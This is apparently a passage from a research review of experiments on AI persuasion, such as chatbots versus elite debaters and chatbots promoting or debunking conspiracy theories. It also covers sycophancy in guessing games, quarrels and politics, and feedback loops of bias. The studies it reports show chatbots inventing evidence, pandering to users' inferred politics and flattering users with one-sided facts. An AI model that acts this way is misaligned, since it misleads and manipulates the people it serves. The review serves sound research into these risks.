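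Their last objection is political. A company that made its AI less accurate would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that required this would fear falling behind. They therefore favour better pooling, which one country or profession can begin on its own.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. Robbins argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the results about stability. If some of them enjoyed teaching regardless of what AI could do, their effort would keep general knowledge from falling below a certain level, much as AI's own discoveries do in the extension.

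## Laboratory experiments on how far AI can change beliefs

Every model described so far assumes that people move towards what an AI tells them. Researchers can measure how far people move by asking their views before and after they talk with a chatbot. A ten-minute conversation changes those views quite a lot, at least for the next few minutes, whereas Barnes's 2021 argument started from evidence that campaigns barely change anyone's mind.

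### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the two typically exchanged messages for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further people moved towards the proposal than the comparison group did.

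| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
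| AI (six models) | – | – | About 13 |

The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, earned more the closer they came to the AI's results, and could win a prize of up to £1,000. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Even with these advantages, they moved people only about two-thirds as far as the AI did. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

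The coaching tool showed the debaters how the researchers had instructed the AI, how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. Their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fourth experiment measured donations because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. When the same people received another pound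 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

The changes in attitude also mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's small remaining effect came from a single short chat. Regular chatbot users have many, and nobody yet knows whether the lasting effects of repeated conversations add up.

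### Many claims, delivered quickly

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited another group of AI persuaders to human-length messages and delayed each message by as long as a debater would take. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

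The most likely reason is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims was strongly correlated with how much people changed their minds. People who talked with the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood were also lower, but only by about half as much.

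The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters seem to have made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12, so a good debater may persuade more with each claim. The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in *Science*, separately tested factors that might make AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 LLMs for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the chatbots one of eight instructions. Telling a chatbot to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. That plain instruction still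 did better than two techniques with a good reputation among political psychologists, reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared, as a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, which can also be used to teach a chatbot to flatter its raters, to predict which reply would persuade the listener most. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. Since a laptop can run a model of that size,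 restrictions on the most powerful systems would not stop anyone from obtaining persuasive AI.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### The most persuasive settings were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an LLM with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. They had first confirmed on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

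The clearest case is two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model also reduced accuracy in the open models, but by much less, about 2 percentage points.

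The evidence suggests that chatbots do not persuade by lying. David Rand, one of the study's researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that false ones increased persuasion.

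The falsehoods look more like a by-product. A chatbot made to produce many facts will presumably use the best-established ones before weaker ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. With the most persuasive settings, a user would therefore see about seven false claims instead of one, and about fifteen true claims instead of five.

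When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed the same, so the trade-off between the two is not inevitable. A developer who cared about accuracy could presumably look for more changes like this. But one who measured only persuasion would have no reason to look, and might unintentionally produce a model that makes more false claims.

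### Voters in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* study on politeness and evidence that Stafford discussed, tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The American conversations took place shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that about six minutes of chat shifted American participants by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that such conversations were often more persuasive than television advertisements.

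A four-point shift is much smaller than the effects on policy proposals. People had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, and probably had much less settled opinions on most of the British policies. A four-point shift on a scale of preference also doesn't amount to four percent of the vote, because most people who move that far still prefer the same candidate.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That makes the experiment less like ordinary life, where a persuader may hide its purpose. Their views shifted anyway, which also suggests that a warning doesn't offer much protection.

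Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, that a model may have better information about one side's case than the other's, and so end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Even if both campaigns used the same chatbot honestly, one side's supporters could come away more misinformed.

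### Whether truth has an advantage

Truth advantage is the extent to which true claims persuade better than false ones when equal effort goes into both. Much of the argument about lock-in depends on how large this advantage is. If it is large, making persuasion easier should improve people's beliefs on the whole, because honest persuaders would usually be more convincing than dishonest ones. If there is no advantage, the outcome depends on who runs more chatbots.

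In the first well-known experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it, using evidence that addressed their own reasons. A comparison group chatted about something else. The result was encouraging, as belief in the theory fell by about 20% and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they examined as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

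In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study to alert readers to a possible problem while the editors investigated. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September. The main analysis now includes 2,044 believers rather than the 2,190 first reported, and it still shows the 20% reduction and its persistence over two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

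However, that chatbot argued only for the truth, so the experiment couldn't show whether a chatbot arguing for a falsehood would have been just as persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Because participants started out uncertain, their beliefs had about as much room to rise as to fall, which made the comparison fair. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found about 91% false and 2% true.

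In three of the experiments, Costello and colleagues allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the other, they required it to use only accurate arguments. The table leaves out one model, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
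| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage when the chatbots were allowed to lie. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. This resembles the situation in the Cambridge argument about persuasive AI, where readers can infer almost nothing about whether a claim is true from how convincing the case for it is.

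In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

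Participants in the first two experiments also found the misleading chatbot less adversarial than the debunking one and rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, perhaps because it supported an idea they already half-believed. The paper also reports that the debunking chatbot had better ratings when all four experiments were pooled, which is hard to reconcile with the first two. In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that debunked it. Because the deception raised trust, at least until participants were told about it, people may not learn from experience to avoid deceptive chatbots.

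### Why false claims work too

What makes chatbots persuasive does not depend on whether their claims are true. In a 14-minute conversation with 37 factual claims, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds, and spending one minute checking each would take 37 minutes. The listener can judge whether a claim sounds specific and relevant, but an invented statistic can sound as specific and relevant as a real one.

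People in the experiments with debaters and canvassers were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Claims probably have to look like evidence to change beliefs. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied features of debunking conversations to find out which ones mattered, and the persuasive effect survived most of the changes. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI persuasion, describes a version in which the researchers barred the AI from using evidence. The AI could only make appeals such as saying that the belief harms other people, and the effect nearly disappeared. It is encouraging that people respond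 to reasons, but it also means that fake reasons can mislead them.

But models that lied more were not reliably more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 told the fewest lies and moved people furthest towards the conspiracy theory, while Gemini 3 Pro told the most and moved them least. The comparison is weak evidence on its own because these models differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that made-up information did not add to persuasion.

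A chatbot can also mislead with true statements. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief in a conspiracy theory still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the claims for it were most accurate. A chatbot can, for example, point out that a government really did lie about something else, and leave out the reasons to think it is telling the truth this time. Fact-checkers who check each claim separately would find little wrong. The factual sycophant in the model by Chandra and colleagues misled its users in much the same way.

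### An instruction to be accurate

A single paragraph of instructions telling GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. With these instructions, it was more effective at debunking the theories than at promoting them.

The rule worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so. It often started giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory but was about a third less effective than before. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the failures to comply, though judging by their figures, the weaker arguments account for nearly half of it. They recruited the participants in this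 experiment separately, and these participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two, so the comparison is less clean than one within a single randomised group. But debunking worked about as well as before, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain much.

GPT-5.2 behaved as though it already had such a rule. Even when allowed to invent evidence, it argued for the theory in only about 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only about 4% of its claims were false. The other three recent models complied at least 88% of the time. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 such resistance was not standard across developers.

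How much protection an accuracy rule gives depends on who is doing the persuading. It would help a great deal against ordinary companies deploying mainstream chatbots carelessly, but much less against a propagandist, who could switch to a model with fewer restrictions or train a small open one. The rule also relies on the model to distinguish true claims from false ones. GPT-4o apparently could do this well enough for chemtrails and the moon landing, which people have argued over for decades, but nobody has shown that the rule would work as well for new rumours.

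### Correcting the damage

After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have deceived them. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. The other experiments gave similar results. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction.

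In Nguyen's terms, these people were in a bubble rather than an echo chamber, because nobody had taught them to distrust the correction. The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be, since the correction arrived within minutes, answered every false claim and came with an admission of deception. In ordinary life, the person doing the correcting rarely knows what the chatbot said, and the listener may not want to hear from them.

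The correction also leaves a gap in the evidence. For ethical reasons, everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also heard the rebuttal before leaving. These experiments therefore can't answer the main question about lock-in, which is how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts when nobody corrects it. The effects of debunking were still present after two months, but this doesn't settle the question, because someone who gives up a false belief may meet more support and less opposition than a new conspiracy believer.

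### Private belief and public sharing

Debunking a conspiracy theory changed what people would share with others much more than promoting it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After a conversation in which Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. For Gemini, the rise was about 4 points.

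Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs from chatbots should spread less from person to person than true ones, making contagion weaker than several of the models assume. The reluctance may also leave false beliefs uncorrected, because a friend can't dispute a belief that its holder never mentions. However, the posts in the experiment were imaginary, so nobody risked their reputation, although earlier research cited by Costello and colleagues found that stated intentions predict real sharing fairly well.

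### Personalisation

Many people have feared that AI would persuade by studying each person's weaknesses, and some early experiments gave this fear some support. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned of a "manipulation machine" that could tailor political advertisements to individuals without human input. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. The difference was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in how liberal a person was was associated with about $2 more, out of $100, for a politician whose message suited liberals.

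Later and larger experiments, which measured changes in opinion, have found that personalisation makes little difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods of personalisation, including telling the chatbot what the person thought and why, and training it on data about people's age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

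One reason may be that the conversation already provides most of the information a chatbot needs to tailor its replies. A person who asks "but what about the cost?" has shown which argument the chatbot should make next, and knowing that she is 43 and votes Conservative adds little. So the result doesn't show that tailoring is unnecessary. It also applies only to the kind of profile that a stranger could buy or collect in a few minutes. None of these experiments tested an assistant that had read somebody's email for a year, or a companion whose user was fond of it, and those are the systems that worried Barnes.

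Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identity and age made no reliable difference.

### How far the results carry outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people first have to agree to talk to the chatbot. Huxiu's commentary describes a test in which Yale researchers advertised on Facebook, offering people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. Of the 8,000 people shown the advertisement, 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages. If a chatbot moves each person who chats with it by 13 points, but fewer than 1% of people do, the average across everyone who saw the advertisement is about a tenth of a point. This calculation applies to campaigns that must find an audience. It matters less for a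 chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already consult, if the developer gives it a slant or if users bring up politics themselves.

The participants also heard from only one persuader, whereas a real voter who talks with a campaign's chatbot can ask another chatbot for the opposing case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were all strangers to the participants, so AI might not beat a friend or a family doctor. These persuaders also had to type, with pasting disabled. Much human persuasion happens face to face, where AI's speed at writing may give it less of an advantage over, for example, a doorstep canvasser.

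Another doubt is that participants may report the attitudes they think the researchers want. The donations and the follow-up surveys make this unlikely to explain the whole effect, since participants who gave such answers in December to be polite would have little reason to repeat them the following September. But the effect remaining in September was 1.9 points, and the larger figures were all measured in the first minutes after a conversation.

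The experiments also tested chatbots meant to change people's minds, whereas everyday chatbots more often answer questions or agree with the user. Separate experiments study this agreement, called sycophancy. Measuring the effects of months of ordinary use requires research outside the laboratory, such as an eight-week field experiment.

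## Experiments on AI search, agreeable answers and shared bias

Most people use chatbots to get an answer or a second opinion. Even when nobody has instructed a chatbot to change their minds, it can influence them by including some facts and not others, or by agreeing with what they already think. Experiments on this kind of influence have had more mixed results than those on deliberate persuasion. In several, agreeable chatbots made people more sure of themselves, but in the broadest one, ordinary chatbots brought people's decisions closer together.

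### A guessing game with a helpful AI

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many suspected "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with sequences such as 8-10-12. These always fit the real rule, which was only that the numbers increase, so people became confident in a rule that was too narrow.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) let an AI choose the sequences instead. They changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and recruited 557 people online. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. They were randomly assigned to different versions of the AI.

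| How the AI chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Obeyed the rule but contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Obeyed the rule and fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The researchers told a fifth version to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of the participants who used it found the rule. Random sequences probably worked best because they contradicted several assumptions at once, whereas a sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but not "going up in equal steps".

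Confirming examples can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose she is considering two rules for three-number sequences, using numbers up to 20. Eight sequences satisfy "even numbers going up by two", and 1,000 satisfy "any three even numbers". If a sequence is drawn at random from those that obey the true rule, 8-10-12 has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Seeing it should multiply her odds for the narrow rule by 125, raising its probability from 50% to over 99%. But if the AI picks sequences to fit her guess, 8-10-12 is equally likely under either rule, and her odds shouldn't change. Like the naive user in the model by Chandra and colleagues, she goes wrong only if she assumes that the AI chose at random.

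Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Across many such reasoners, the average belief in each rule does not change after the first piece of evidence, however many examples the AI supplies, while each individual grows more certain.

The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can withhold useful surprises without anyone intending it. People given random sequences succeeded much more often than people using ordinary GPT-5.1. More people dropped out of the random version, but its success rate would still be roughly a quarter if all of them were counted as failures. The evidence that ordinary GPT-5.1 is equivalent to a deliberately confirming AI is weaker. Their success rates were 6% and 8%, but the test would have counted them as equivalent even if they had differed by almost 12 percentage points.

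The game also had low stakes. Two unexpected sequences cut people's confidence in their guesses by 57 points, so they were in an epistemic bubble rather than an echo chamber. Because everyone started from the same three numbers, an AI that confirmed first guesses would tend to preserve a shared error. On a political question, where people start from different guesses, the same behaviour would preserve their disagreement.

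### Quarrels and politics

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged against the poster.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such replies do. In one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in somebody else's quarrel. People trusted a reply less when they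 were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much in both cases.

None of these experiments had a neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include one in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with the agreeable AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Perhaps much of the gap in the earlier experiments came from criticism. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as quiet approval. If so, comparing an agreeable AI with a neutral one would understate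 the effect of agreement.

The main evidence on politics comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions*, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. The researchers told it to validate people's views on gun control, told it to question those views, or gave it no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Later experiments used newer models and added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics.

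People who talked to chatbots told to agree with them became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and they thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy. When people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, the result is fragmentation. The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts and others only validate. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which claims that looked like evidence changed minds.

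Most people, however, use chatbots that haven't been instructed to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' study had no effect on political attitudes.

### Advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary chatbots on a much wider range of questions. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax a person owes, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. The researchers took the set from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT's style.

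The chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it flattered people more than it criticised them. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, 82% predicted that talking with a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Among people who decided alone, the average choices of those leaning one way and those leaning the other were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking with the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap grew significantly on only one of the 30 tasks, about as many as chance would produce.

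The likely reason is that people already know the case for their own side. For example, someone who has $3 and can share it with a stranger may be inclined to keep it. If a chatbot gives her three reasons to keep the money and two to share it, the three may be familiar and the two may be new, so even a lopsided list can widen what she considers. Accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer, so the chatbot did more than add noise to people's choices.

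Sycophancy can still do harm. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the chatbot instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. About 77% of its considerations supported the user. The gap between the two sides was then about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra agreement had cancelled the benefit but hadn't driven people apart.

People also had little of their identity at stake in tasks such as dividing water between two growing seasons, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that politics or conflicts between groups may turn out differently. But their result explains why ordinary GPT-5.1 could hold people back in the guessing game while similar models helped here. People learned nothing new from an example that fitted their guess in the game, whereas more than a third of what the chatbot said in these conversations pointed the other way.

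Choices that move closer together are a mild form of homogenisation. This is welcome on the tax question, because people were converging on the correct answer. But there is no correct amount to give a stranger, so the experiment can't show whether people decided better or just more alike. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions a related argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times*, that AI tends to draw its users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement.

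### Do people prefer the agreeable version?

If users reward agreement, developers have a reason to make chatbots more agreeable. Whether users do so depends on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The table shows their result alongside the others.

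| Study | What the agreeable version competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving version | People rated its answers 9–15% higher and were 13% more willing to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | A version that challenged them | People consistently preferred the agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging version | 54.6% chose the agreeable one |
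| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | People found the more agreeable one slightly less useful and enjoyable |

People therefore like agreement better than criticism, but they don't seem to want more agreement than current chatbots provide, which is quite a lot. Naveed and Fain tested two versions of a chatbot with a simulated user who repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. The ordinary version ended up with the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the version that put accuracy first. People rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying, even though its instructions told it to stay courteous. The researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way it came across.

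People changed their opinions in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But they lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed moderate effects on opinion.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no clear upward trend after 2024. This is evidence against a race towards ever more flattering chatbots. It also suggests the market may settle at a level of agreement that users like and have little reason to question. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic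 AI "objective" or "honest".

Flattery can also arouse suspicion. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a chatbot that adapted to people's opinions seemed authentic and gained their trust when its tone was neutral. Agreement didn't bring the same benefit when the chatbot was also full of compliments, so people may trust a sycophantic chatbot most when it doesn't sound sycophantic.

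Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, in which 1,364 people spent three weeks either without an AI or discussing personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging one. The agreeable AI didn't make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it had no effect on their intellectual humility. It did make them feel more understood. By the end, its users were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people, though they spent just as much time with others. If people continued to shift toward AI for advice, this could matter more than any single flattering answer, because friends are one of the ways people find out they are wrong. The AI in this study kept no record of earlier conversations, so a product that does might have a stronger effect.

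### Narrow questions and confident answers

People can bias a search by how they word it. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often search for what they already suspect, typing "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would bring up both sides. The search engine returns what they asked for, and they don't notice that their query was slanted.

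Conversation may make this worse. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) reported two experiments comparing ordinary web search with search through an LLM. People using the LLM asked more questions aimed at confirming their views. This increased selective exposure, the tendency to take in information one already agrees with, and their opinions became more polarised. The effect was stronger when the LLM reinforced their views. Neither adding references to the answers nor using an LLM that argued against the user did much to reduce selective exposure. These results point towards fragmentation, though chatbots have changed so much since 2024 that the size of the effect could be quite different now.

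A chatbot can also adjust its answer to the person asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) used LLMs to pose as users with different politics and talk with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots recommended different news sources to them and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. Researchers at Penn State similarly found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer them from the conversation, which suggests that longer histories could bring more tailoring. Both results concern chatbots' answers and don't show that real readers end up believing different things.

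*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests how the detail and confidence of an AI response affect its influence on people. In the study, 304 people judged factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale, read an AI response and then judged again. Hedged responses, with phrases like "I'm not sure", moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position on average. Emphatic ones, with words like "undoubtedly", moved them 13.2 points, and plain statements moved them 15.6. Plain statements also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic statements did not. Responses with more facts, statistics and citations moved people further.

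The plain tone was both the model's default and the most persuasive style. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to check an answer when the AI expressed uncertainty. People may therefore be both more convinced by an answer that never hedges and less likely to check it.

These figures suggest that if two readers with different politics got the same fact, one in plain words and the other hedged, their beliefs would end up about five points further apart. That gap is small for one answer but could add up over many. People moved towards whatever the AI said, so the experiment itself points to neither homogenisation nor fragmentation. People's accuracy on factual claims rose from 63% to 80%, but the AI was always right on those claims, so the experiment can't show how well people resist false answers.

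### Learning a bias from an AI that learned it from people

Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied what happens when an AI picks up a slight bias from one group of people and passes it on to another. They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Although the sets were balanced, people answered "sad" about 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" about 65% of the time.

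When the evidence is weak, a network can exaggerate a small bias in its data even if nothing is wrong with its training. For example, if some sets of faces are too ambiguous to read and people call them sad 53% of the time, the network will match people's answers most often by calling all of those sets sad.

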